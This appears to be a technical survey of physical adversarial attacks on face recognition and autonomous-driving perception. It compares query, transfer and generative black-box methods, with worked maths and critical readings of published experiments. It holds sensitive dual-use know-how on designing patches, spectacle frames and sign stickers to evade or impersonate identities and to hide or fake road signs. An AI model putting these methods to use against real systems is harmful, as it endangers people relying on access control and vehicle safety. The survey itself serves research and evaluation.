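# Physical adversarial attacks on face recognition and autonomous driving: query, transfer and generative methods compared

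## How face recognition and driving systems see, and what a physical attack changes

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to something in front of a camera that makes a computer-vision model misread the scene. The change may be a sticker on a road sign, a poster, or a pair of patterned spectacle frames. The attacker does not alter the software. Much of the research is on face recognition and automated driving, because an error there can open a door to the wrong person or take a car through a junction without stopping. Attackers usually cannot inspect the model inside a commercial product, but they can query the product repeatedly, prepare the design on a different model, or search among the pictures that an image generator produces.

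### From a face to a list of numbers

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides a face recognition system into a camera, a pre-processing module and a model. Pre-processing removes noise from the image and brings the face into a standard position. The model is a deep neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. Engineers have fitted its coefficients, called parameters, to a large collection of labelled photographs.

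*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a face recognition model that later attack studies have used as a target. The model takes a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers, called the face's embedding. The embedding can be read as an arrow in 512-dimensional space whose direction represents the person's identity. During training, the method adds 0.5 radians (about 29°) to the angle between each photograph's embedding and the reference direction for the right person, which makes the task harder. To reduce its error, the network must then place one person's embeddings close together and far from everyone else's.

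To compare two faces, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors a and b, which is (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the results and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the similarity reaches a threshold the operator chose.

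Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, every embedding had length 1, and the cosine threshold for a match were 0.6. Alice's stored embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a new photograph of her gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, so the system reports a match. Bob's stored embedding is (0, 0.6, 0.8). Alice's new photograph scores 0.36 against it, so the system does not take her for Bob.

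Real embeddings show a similar gap. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 28° (cosine 0.88) between a photograph's embedding and the centre of the same person's embeddings, and of 67° (cosine 0.40) between one person's centre and the nearest other person's. These are averages, and differences in pose or age push photographs of the same person further apart, so no threshold suits every use.

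A strict threshold rejects impostors but also some genuine users. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues faced this trade-off in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) with two models that output a probability for each known person rather than a cosine. On one model, a threshold of 0.85 produced no false acceptances in their test data and still accepted 92.31% of genuine images. On the other, eliminating false acceptances would have cut genuine acceptances to 41.42%, so they used a threshold of 0.90, which gave a false acceptance rate of 0.4%.

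Face systems use these comparisons for verification and identification. Verification checks whether a face belongs to one claimed person, as when a phone checks its owner, and needs a single comparison. Identification tries to determine whose face it is by comparing the image with a gallery of stored embeddings and ranking the results, as a station watch list does. The larger the gallery, the more likely it is that some stranger's embedding lies close to the image's. An attack that succeeds at one task may fail at the other, because an impersonator unlocking a phone only has to look similar enough to the owner to pass a threshold, while one facing a gallery must also match the target more closely than anyone else in it.

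### From a video frame to a road sign

Traffic-sign recognition uses a camera to find road signs and report them to the driver or the driving software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of this function for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

A sign recogniser needs a detector, a model that locates and labels every object in the scene, because a classifier only gives one label to a picture assumed to contain the object. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explain how this works in YOLO v2, a detector fast enough for live video. The network divides the frame into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For every box it outputs a position and size, a box confidence (the probability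 that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1. A box with confidence 0.8 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 and is kept. If an attacker could push both numbers down to 0.3, the product would be 0.09 and the sign would disappear from the output. Finally, the software removes boxes that largely duplicate one another. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then label them.

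The detector repeats this process for each new frame. As the car approaches, the sign grows, moves into other grid cells and changes its angle to the camera. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a practical attack on a detector has to work on most frames, not just one or a few. A detector that misses a sign at 25 metres may still detect it at 20 metres, and by their figures that is about the braking distance at 60 km/h on a dry road.

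Signs are only one part of what a driving system has to perceive. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, a survey since extended to work up to 2025, also list attacks on these tasks:

- **Traffic lights.** One group put translucent stickers on the camera lens, which blur part of the view.
- **Other vehicles.** Researchers paint camouflage patterns on cars so that detectors miss them, mostly in simulators or on toy cars, for reasons of cost and safety.
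- **Lane markings.** A patch that looks like dirt on the road can mislead software that keeps a car in its lane.
- **Depth.** Some driving systems estimate distance from a single camera image, and a printed pattern can distort the estimate.
- **LiDAR.** This sensor measures distance with laser pulses. Attackers have used 3D-printed shapes on vehicle roofs, and lasers of their own that create false obstacles or hide real ones.

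### What the attacker alters and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is usually defined as an input that somebody has changed very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the notation of *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a model M classifies a clean input C correctly, M(C) = y, but classifies a nearly identical input A incorrectly, M(A) ≠ y. Random noise causes far fewer errors than these deliberate changes, even when the noise is much larger.

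That definition fits digital files better than physical objects. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace the difference to two extra steps, manufacturing the pattern and capturing it again with a camera. Both steps lose detail, so a change too faint for people to notice may not survive. Most physical attackers therefore use a visible patch, a bounded region that they can fill with any strong colours, and try to make it look harmless, like a sticker or a pair of glasses. If x is the original image, p the pattern and M now a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is (1 − M) · x + M · p, which leaves everything outside the patch unchanged. A few attacks leave the face or sign untouched. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted sticker on the camera, and *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a reflection in the space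 between the camera and the face.

How well an attacker can choose p depends on access. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, which show whether making each pixel lighter or darker would bring the model closer to the desired mistake. An attacker with black-box access has none of this. Authors use "black-box" for two situations that differ greatly in difficulty. In some experiments the attacker may submit images and read the model's answers, while in others the attacker gets no answers before the finished object meets the target.

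### Four goals, and why dodging is usually the easiest for a face

Sharif and colleagues distinguish two goals in attacks on face recognition. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries to avoid being recognised, while in an impersonation attack they try to be recognised as a particular other person. The dodger has to bring the cosine similarity between their embedding and their own stored embedding below the threshold, and the impersonator has to bring the similarity with that person's stored embedding above it.

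The corresponding goals in driving are hiding and appearing. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Within a single frame, hiding requires every box that could report the sign to fall below the threshold, but appearing requires only one box to rise above it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes explicit that, in an appearing attack, people must not see the sign either. A detector that reports a genuine stop sign has made no mistake, even if someone put the sign where it doesn't belong.

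Dodging is usually easier than impersonation because any wrong answer will do. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) expresses the general distinction as f(x) ≠ y₀ for an untargeted attack, which needs any output except the true one, and f(x) = yₜ for a targeted attack, which needs one chosen output. One of the models in the study by Sharif and colleagues could recognize 143 people, so 142 answers would count as a successful dodge but only one as a successful impersonation. If the system uses a threshold, a dodge also succeeds when the result is "no match".

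In the three-number example, suppose Alice puts on a patch that moves her embedding to (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its cosine with her stored embedding is 0.48, below the threshold of 0.6, so she has dodged recognition. Its cosine with Bob's embedding is also 0.48, so the system doesn't accept her as Bob either. To impersonate him, she would have to move her embedding further toward his. A stricter threshold would make dodging easier and impersonating Bob harder.

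Experiments mostly support the view that dodging is easier than impersonation, though the samples are small. Sharif and colleagues had three people wear adversarial spectacle frames against two models. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of images and impersonation in 16% to 100%. Dodging had the higher success rate in four of the six wearer-model pairings and tied in the other two. When they applied the thresholds described above, one wearer's impersonation rate fell from 87.87% to 48.48%, and the two lowest rates, both about 16%, fell to zero. On Face++, a commercial recognition service, adding randomly coloured glasses to digital images was enough to dodge in several cases, so they focused on impersonation there. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which used infrared lights on a cap, reported 100% success for dodging. For impersonation, it reported only the chance of finding a workable light pattern,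 which was over 70%.

One wearer could not dodge one of the two models at all with the standard frames, and needed larger ones to reach an 80% success rate. He was the only person who wore glasses in that model's training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. Dodging is more likely to work when more wrong answers are acceptable, but it can still be hard for a particular face and model.

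### From printed photographs to production cars

Over about ten years, physical attacks on neural networks have progressed from printed images to commercial products. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. The adversarial spectacle frames followed the same year. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) used stickers that made a classifier misread a real stop sign in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that the same signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. These detectors have to find the sign in the image, whereas the classifier had received images already cropped to it. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues designed attacks for detectors,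 with posters that fooled YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames and stickers that fooled it in 63.5%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, and by 2024 Wang, Xie and colleagues were testing published attacks on four production car models. In face recognition, the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes 3D adversarial shapes that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems, and *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) displays its patches on a smartphone screen to evade a real face recognition camera.

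Most of the early work assumed white-box access, partly for convenience. Kurakin and colleagues say that full knowledge let them use a single model in all their experiments, without training a second one of similar quality. They expected the results to carry over to models the attacker could not inspect, but offered only a small phone-app demonstration of this. White-box access also suited the question researchers were asking at the time, whether an adversarial pattern could still work after being printed and photographed. Because they had gradients, they could attribute a failure to the printing or photography rather than to a poor search. Gradients also made the search practical. Sharif and colleagues reported that a full run for one pair of frames took about 4.4 hours on a laptop.

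The balance has since shifted towards black-box attacks. Wei and colleagues list five white-box attacks on traffic-sign recognition, dating from 2018 to 2021, and four black-box ones, dating from 2021 to 2024. Outsiders have little choice but to use black-box methods against commercial products, because the sign recognisers in popular cars are closed-source and Wang, Xie and colleagues know of no generally effective way to reverse-engineer them.

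## Query, transfer and generative: what the three names distinguish

Query and transfer are alternative ways for an attacker who cannot inspect a commercial product to tell a good design from a bad one. "Generative" describes how the attacker produces the design, so a generative attack can also be a query or transfer attack. Research papers usually name black-box attacks after the method they use, and often list all three types side by side in one table of results, as if they were mutually exclusive.

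### Where the information comes from, and what the attacker searches

In a query attack, the attacker uses the target's answers to improve the design. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) defines a query as sending one input to "the model under attack" and noting the output. The attack is score-based if the answer is a number, such as a similarity, and decision-based if it is only a label or a yes or no. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and added an intermediate case, in which the service returns scores for only its few most likely labels. This is common in commercial services, yet they found only one published attack designed for it.

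In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the design entirely on a substitute model, usually using its gradients. The finished design succeeds if the target shares the substitute's weakness. Suya and colleagues call attacks that combine a substitute model with queries to the target hybrid. The attacker might start a query search from a design that already fools a substitute, or use the target's outputs to make the substitute more like the target.

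In a generative attack, the attacker considers only designs that an image generator can produce. The generator is a network that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a picture, and the attacker varies z instead of individual pixels. One kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), is trained to produce pictures that a second network, trained to detect artificial pictures, classifies as real. Another, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

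Let S be the set of patterns the attacker will consider, and let L(p) be a number that falls as pattern p gets closer to the attacker's goal. Every attack searches S for a p that makes L(p) small. A query attacker computes L from the target model's outputs, while a transfer attacker computes it from a substitute model's outputs. A generative attacker sets S to the patterns G(z) that a generator G can produce from inputs z, which doesn't determine how L is computed.

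Suppose Alice wants a forehead patch that stops a door camera from recognising her. She could test candidate patches on the door camera itself or on a face recognition model on her own laptop. Either way, the candidates could be arbitrary pixel patterns, or they could be pictures of flowers made by a generator. This gives four possible attacks, and the two that use the generator are generative.

Researchers also use "generative" for a network trained to turn an ordinary photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. Suya and colleagues list such networks among both query-free and query-based attacks, so this sense of the word doesn't indicate where an attack gets its information either.

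### Known attacks on two axes

Recent papers mostly leave "generative" out of their lists of black-box attacks. *DiffAttack* (2026) divides these attacks into query-based and transfer-based, and classifies its own as transfer-based although a diffusion model produces its faces. GenAP, a face patch attack that searches a generator's outputs using substitute models, is also transfer-based. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) and *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) also search a generator's outputs, but they query the target model. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) combines a generator, a local model and the target's scores.

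An attacker without a generator can still search a smaller space than all possible pixels. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) build a patch from soft-edged blobs. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes that a patch's location can also be a variable. RHDE, a comparison method in *SAP-DIFF* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the printed sticker fixed and searches only for the best place on the face. By contrast, GRAPHITE, a query attack that designs stickers for road signs, works with pixels.

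| What the attacker searches | Information from a substitute | Information from the target | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Kurakin and colleagues' phone-app test | GRAPHITE | Query searches that start from a substitute's result |
| Simple shapes or positions | Kaznacheev and colleagues, with FaceNet as the target | Kaznacheev and colleagues, with ArcFace as the target; RHDE | – |
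| A generator's pictures | GenAP; *DiffAttack* | Lapid and colleagues; Na and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |

### GaP: thousands of queries, none of them to the final target

Kaznacheev and colleagues appear twice in the table because the information source depends on which model counts as the target. Their Gaussian Patch (GaP) is a grey, symmetrical rectangle for the forehead. It is meant for dodging, and one design should work for any wearer.

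The search begins with a blank patch. At each step, the program generates a batch of random elliptical blobs and adds each one separately to the current patch. It uses an ArcFace model to measure how similar each patched face is to photographs of the same person, and keeps the blob that lowers the similarity most. It occasionally restarts from a blank patch, saving the best design so far, so that a bad early choice doesn't spoil the whole run. A step takes about 32 queries. The abstract gives a total of about 10,000 queries, but the run plotted in the paper uses about 20,000, or some 625 steps.

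Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the setting as strictly black-box because the search uses no gradients. They also call ArcFace their surrogate, and anyone can download and run such a model. They then test the finished patch on FaceNet, an older face recognition model. The search never queried FaceNet, so the number of queries to it is zero under the 2019 survey's definition. GaP is therefore a score-based query attack on ArcFace and a transfer attack on FaceNet, although it does not use the surrogate's gradients.

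The paper justifies limiting the number of queries by citing the rate limits of commercial services, such as the 20 transactions a minute on the free tier of Microsoft's face service. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. But an attacker who runs ArcFace locally faces no such limit, and the paper contains no test on a commercial service.

In the digital tests, a success is a pair of photographs of the same person whose similarity falls below the model's threshold once one of them carries the patch. The success rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild, in per cent, were:

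| Patch | ArcFace (supplied the scores) | FaceNet (unseen) | SphereFace (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Piece of another person's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| GaP | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, GaP reached 69.0% on ArcFace and 86.9% on FaceNet.

GaP thus did better on two models that were not used to design it than on the one that was. Kaznacheev and colleagues present this as strong transferability. The grafted forehead suggests that FaceNet, at least, may just be easier to fool, since an unoptimised strip of someone else's skin fooled it in 68.2% of cases. Compared with the graft, GaP's optimisation added 75 percentage points on ArcFace but only 18.2 on FaceNet.

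The graft is a hard baseline to beat because it carries real facial texture from a different person. GaP beats the plain rectangle by 70.5 points on FaceNet, and it beats the graft by 40.8 points on SphereFace. But the designs that the team rejected transferred poorly. A colour version fooled ArcFace in 70.1% of cases and FaceNet in 58.2%, ten points below the graft. Versions without symmetry or without restarts reached 68.5% and 68.7% on FaceNet, hardly better than the graft, although the paper describes the detailed FaceNet numbers as still in preparation. What the search learned from ArcFace probably does transfer, but GaP's higher score on FaceNet than on ArcFace is better evidence that FaceNet is a weak target than that GaP transfers well.

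In the physical test, ten participants wore the patch in 60-second videos, indoors and in daylight, while walking towards the camera and turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. ArcFace misidentified them in 63.4% to 71.6% of frames, and FaceNet in 92.0% to 99.4%. There are no figures for the same people without a patch, or with a plain or grafted one, so it is unclear how much of FaceNet's 99% is due to the pattern. The ArcFace result is more persuasive, because covering the forehead barely affected that model in the digital tests. The success criterion also seems to have changed. Each frame was compared with a gallery that included ten photographs of each participant, and the attack appears to have counted as a success whenever a stranger's face scored higher than the wearer's own, whatever the threshold.

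### Asking the target about a generator's pictures

Latent-space query attacks are the clearest example of attacks that are both generative and query-based. Na and colleagues applied HopSkipJump, an existing decision-based attack on pixels, to the latent vectors of a face-generating GAN and called the result Latent-HSJA.

The attacker wants an image that resembles Alice but that the model identifies as Bob, and starts with a photograph of each. An encoder network converts each photograph into a latent vector from which the generator can roughly reproduce it. The search starts at Bob's vector and moves towards Alice's while the model still outputs "Bob". Near the boundary where the output changes, the program submits slightly different faces to estimate the boundary's direction, and uses the outputs to choose the next step. The search minimises the distance between the latent vectors w_adv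 and w_Alice while keeping F(G(w_adv)) = Bob, where F is the target model and G is the generator.

The search keeps only images labelled "Bob", so its success rate is 100% by construction, and the useful measure is how much the final face looks like Alice. Na and colleagues compared the pixel and latent versions on a classifier of 307 people. The latent search's generator helped when queries were few but became a limitation when there were many. After 1,000 queries, the average similarity to the source face was 0.719 for the latent search and 0.569 for the pixel search. After 10,000 the two were nearly equal, at 0.811 and 0.821, and after 20,000 the pixel search led by 0.895 to 0.819.

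Even this careful comparison slightly favours the generator. Na and colleagues measured the pixel attack's similarity to the original photograph, but the latent attack's similarity to the generator's reproduction of that photograph, so the latent attack's score did not count any error in the reproduction. They also tried Latent-HSJA on Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, with the company's permission. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each gave an average similarity of 0.694, lower than on their own model. All the images in both experiments were digital files.

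Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, say that latent searches stall because a latent vector can change in far fewer directions than an image's pixels can, and because the generator cannot reproduce the starting photograph exactly. To address this, they add the difference between two generated images to the original photograph: x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀). This preserves the photograph's detail, but the result is no longer a generator output, so the attack falls between the pixel and generator rows of the table.

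On face identification, Khine and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9999 after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.811 for Latent-HSJA. The two numbers may not measure the same thing. Khine and colleagues describe their measure as structural similarity, which compares local image patterns. The 0.811 matches the figure in the 2022 paper, which cites a face recognition network for its measure.

Lapid and colleagues provide a cleaner test on a different task, hiding people from object detectors. They used a GAN whose latent vector has about 120 numbers, compared with 196,608 values in a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels. Each attack read the detector's scores and had a nominal budget of 110,000 queries. They tried random search and an evolution strategy, which tests random variations of the current design and moves towards the better ones. The results below give the average precision for people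 with the detector Tiny-YOLOv3, which was 100% without a patch and falls as the detector misses more people.

| Search method | Pixels | Generator's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 79.6% | 68.2% |
| Evolution strategy (best run) | 77.7% | 23.2% |

Switching to the generator alone lowered precision by 11.4 points and switching to the evolution strategy alone lowered it by 1.9, but doing both lowered it by 56.4. The attack worked because it combined the two, so neither "generative" nor "query" alone describes it fairly. The search algorithm also matters within the pixel column, where Sparse-RS, which changes small squares of the patch, lowered precision to 41.6%. Even the worst of the eight runs that combined the generator with the evolution strategy reached 33.4%, so the combination's advantage doesn't depend on one lucky run.

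The budget figure of 110,000 is the number of candidate patches, 110 in each of 1,000 rounds. The published algorithm averages each candidate's score over a set of images, so the number of images submitted could be much higher. Lapid and colleagues left tests with printed patches to future work.

### One hundred fixed questions

Kim and colleagues combine a generator with queries, without a step-by-step search. They create a face that a face recognition service accepts as the target, even though it looks like a different person, often of the other sex.

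The idea rests on a conjecture that the embeddings of women's faces fill out k perpendicular directions and their combinations. Kim and colleagues support this by mixing such directions and checking that the reconstructed faces still show the chosen attribute. If it holds, keeping only the part of a man's embedding that lies along those k directions, and stretching it back to length 1, gives the closest embedding to his within the women's region.

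If an embedding x of length 1 points in a random direction, the expected squared cosine between x and its stretched projection is k/d. We can choose coordinates so that the first k axes span the women's region. Since x₁² + … + x_d² = 1, each of the d squares averages 1/d. The cosine equals the length of the projection before stretching, so its square is x₁² + … + x_k², which averages k/d.

With k = 128 and d = 512, the expected squared cosine is 128/512 = 0.25, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60°. According to Kim and colleagues, many systems set their threshold no stricter than 70°, a cosine of 0.342, so the new face would typically pass as the man. A single random direction would give a cosine of about 0.04. About 60 directions are enough to reach the 70° threshold on average, from k/d = 0.342². Real embeddings are not random directions, but in a check with directions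 taken from faces, the projections came closer than the formula predicts.

An attacker with white-box access could compute the projection directly. Commercial services don't reveal embeddings, so Kim and colleagues compare the target's photograph with 100 fixed faces and use the service's scores in place of coordinates. A local model and a network that turns embeddings back into faces then produce the image. The attack is non-adaptive because its queries never depend on earlier scores. This matters for stateful detection, a defence that looks for users who submit many near-duplicate images.

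The abstract describes this as a single query consisting of 100 images, but if each comparison counts as a query, it takes 100 queries for each target. To correct for overlap between the 100 faces, the attacker also needs the service's scores for pairs of them, which takes 10,000 comparisons, or 4,950 without repeats and self-comparisons. The attacker can reuse those scores for every later target. Without the correction, the best success rate on Amazon's face-comparison service fell from 93.87% to 69.33%.

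That 93.87% was the highest of eight results at Amazon's default threshold; the lowest was 66.62%. An attack counted as successful only if it produced both a match and the intended attribute. At the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the highest success rate was 13.70%.

A further test on celebrity photographs compared the method with and without queries. Without any scores from Amazon, it succeeded in 22.2% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the attribute. With 100 scores for each target, it succeeded in 92.0% to 99.2%. The generated faces came from the same kind of search space both times, so most of the gain must have come from the scores.

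Whether this counts as a physical attack is debatable. The adversarial face is wholly synthetic and is submitted to the service as a file, so it never has to survive changes in light, distance or angle as a printed or worn object would. Kim and colleagues did use such images as profile pictures on dating apps and obtained verification badges. In the live check, however, the camera recorded the researchers' real, undisguised faces, which the service compared with the stored adversarial image. The attack has consequences in the physical world, but by the usual definition it is a digital attack on a system that also has a camera. Its success rates are weak evidence of what a printed patch could do.

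### Which comparisons are well formed

A comparison between query and transfer attacks makes sense if the target, the goal and the search space stay the same. Lapid and colleagues make this possible by also testing their patches on detectors that weren't used to design them. On YOLOv5s, a patch designed with that detector's own scores cut average precision to 28.6%, while one designed on Tiny-YOLOv3 cut it to 36.0%. On L-DETR, which has a different architecture, the figures were 57.3% and 77.7%. Querying the target helped in both cases, but it didn't with Sparse-RS, where the patch designed on Tiny-YOLOv3 cut average precision on YOLOv5s to 57.8% and the patch designed on YOLOv5s itself cut it only to 63.0%.

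Comparing a search through a generator with a direct search over pixels is meaningful if both get the same information and budget. They did in the detector experiment, and also in the test of Latent-HSJA, except that similarity was measured differently. Generative and transfer methods can't be meaningfully compared as separate groups, because GenAP and *DiffAttack* belong to both.

Wang, Yao and colleagues report results on ArcFace for three attacks that differ in several ways at once. GenAP impersonated the target person in 53.5% of cases with no queries, RHDE in 63.44% with an average of 507 queries, and their own diffusion-based attack, SAP-DIFF, in 98% with 25. SAP-DIFF's higher success rate may not be due to diffusion alone, because the attack also requires the target model's embeddings, which they acknowledge many commercial services withhold. The published algorithm also takes the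 gradient of a loss that contains the target model's embedding of the patched face, and they don't explain how to obtain that gradient from queries. If the experiments computed it directly, the 98% is a white-box result. When the team designed patches on FaceNet alone and tried them on three commercial services, the success rates were 3.5%, 0% and 6%.

A fair comparison requires equal access, but that is not enough, because some algorithms are better developed than others. Suya and colleagues built an attack for services that return only the top label's score and allowed it 100,000 queries. It clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting but did worse than an existing attack that receives no scores. An attacker can always ignore the score, so this result reflects the quality of the algorithms rather than the value of knowing it. In another experiment, they gave an older attack the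 same substitute models as a newer one, and the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

When assessing a particular product, it is reasonable to compare attacks from different columns of the table if the comparison fixes what an attacker could do to that product. For example, a face recognition door that only opens or stays shut, and locks after a few failures, provides no scores for a GaP-style search, but a patch designed beforehand on ArcFace needs only one attempt. The attacker could make the patch with or without a generator, and these limits don't determine which works better.

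## What makes an attack physically realisable

An attacker who gets one attempt at a locked door needs a patch that works when worn, at whatever angle and in whatever light the camera sees it. An attack is physically realisable if someone can make it from real material or light, and if a camera's picture of the result still causes the intended error under the conditions of use. Wang, Liu and colleagues build both steps into their definition. In simplified notation, the model receives the image

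x + capture(make(p), c),

where x is the original scene, p is the pattern on the attacker's computer, "make" stands for printing or other manufacture, and "capture" for photography under conditions c, such as distance, angle and light. The attacker chooses p freely and has some control over the manufacture, but usually little over c.

### Size, appearance and simulated success

The smallest perturbations are the hardest to realise physically. In digital tests, Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces so slightly that the average pixel changed by 1.7 levels out of 255, and every attack succeeded. When they printed a pattern and scanned it back in, that process alone changed the average pixel by 22.9 levels, over 13 times as much. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that an attack generally needs a larger change to work across a wider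 range of views.

Natural appearance is separate from physical realisability because it affects whether people nearby notice the attack, not whether it works through a camera. A garish poster can be realisable, and a pattern that passes for ordinary make-up may stop working when its wearer turns. Sharif and colleagues wanted their spectacle frames to be both realisable and inconspicuous. They acknowledged that only studies with human subjects could properly measure inconspicuousness, and left those studies for later.

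An attack that succeeds digitally under simulated transformations may rarely succeed physically. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) digitally pasted patches onto objects seen from less than a metre away and more than 45° off-centre, and the patches fooled the model in 59.85% of the images. In photographs of the printed patches taken from the same positions, they fooled it in 0.19%.

### Optimising for many views at once

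Early adversarial examples typically weakened when someone rotated or shifted the image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with expectation over transformation, which optimises an attack's average success over many simulated views. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, y the class the attacker wants, and T a collection of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of brightness, from which the program draws at random. The search maximises

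E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards a high probability for the wanted class. The second penalises visible difference, measured by d, and λ sets how much that matters. At each step the program draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through them and adjusts x′.

Suppose T contains only two equally likely views, from the front and from the side. Design A gives the target class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while design B gives it 0.6 from both. Ignoring the penalty, A scores (−0.01 − 4.61)/2 = −2.31 and B scores −0.51. The method therefore selects B, even though A works far better from the front.

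A transformation can also be a complete 3D rendering, so Athalye and colleagues could optimise the surface colours of solid objects. In simulation, the model gave the target class for 96.4% of views of 1,000 flat images and 83.4% of views of 200 coloured 3D models. They then added camera noise and printing errors to T, 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The model classified a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. Two objects are too few to estimate how much the success rate typically falls between simulation and printed objects, but they show that an attack can still work after manufacture and from a wide range of viewpoints.

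The weak point is the choice of T, the distribution of transformations. Athalye and colleagues call theirs a proxy, since capturing the true one would require a perfect model of all the physics involved. Yuan and Zhang used 3D reconstructions of 59 real scenes to test which simulated changes matter most. Patches optimised without transformations worked almost only near the original viewpoint. Geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective, accounted for most of the improvement. Training only on blur and noise, or only on reduced camera resolution, left success close to zero in most conditions. Strengthening the transformations beyond a certain range brought no consistent gain.

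### Masks, printable colours and smoothness

Expectation over transformation deals mainly with "capture". Attackers add other constraints to deal with "make".

The mask confines the pattern to a surface the attacker can reach, such as a stop sign but not the sky behind it. However, it also fixes the pattern's position, and the finished object may not end up exactly there. To allow for some error, Sharif and colleagues shifted their digital eyeglass frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees during the search.

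Their non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. They printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the resulting colours to a set P of 30. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from every colour in P, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. Suppose a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.8 would score 0, a pixel of 0.5 would score 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a white pixel of 1.0 would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

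The score is specific to one printer, camera and lighting condition. A printable colour may also come out different from the one requested, so Sharif and colleagues made a separate map from requested to printed colours and used it to compensate.

The smoothness term, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²].

The smoothness term is zero for a plain surface and high for a fine black-and-white chequerboard. Cameras tend to lose abrupt changes between adjacent pixels, so a smoother pattern should survive better. However, the term does not account for distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) points out that changing the distance or angle rescales the patch in the image and invariably weakens it.

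Yuan and Zhang found that the printability score made almost no difference to where a patch worked, and that smoothness helped only modestly. Their comparison could not show the benefit the printability score is meant to provide, because they inserted digital patches into reconstructed scenes without printing them. It does suggest that restricting the colours weakens the attack only slightly. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of patches seen from above, similarly found that a set of measured ink colours was favourable for attack, and that this was not because the set was small or muted.

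### How precise a transform-robustness figure is

*GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) defines transform-robustness as an attack's expected success rate over a distribution of transformations, and estimates it from a random sample of them. Unlike the average of log-probabilities above, this estimate requires only the model's final labels, so a query attacker can compute it with one query per sampled transformation.

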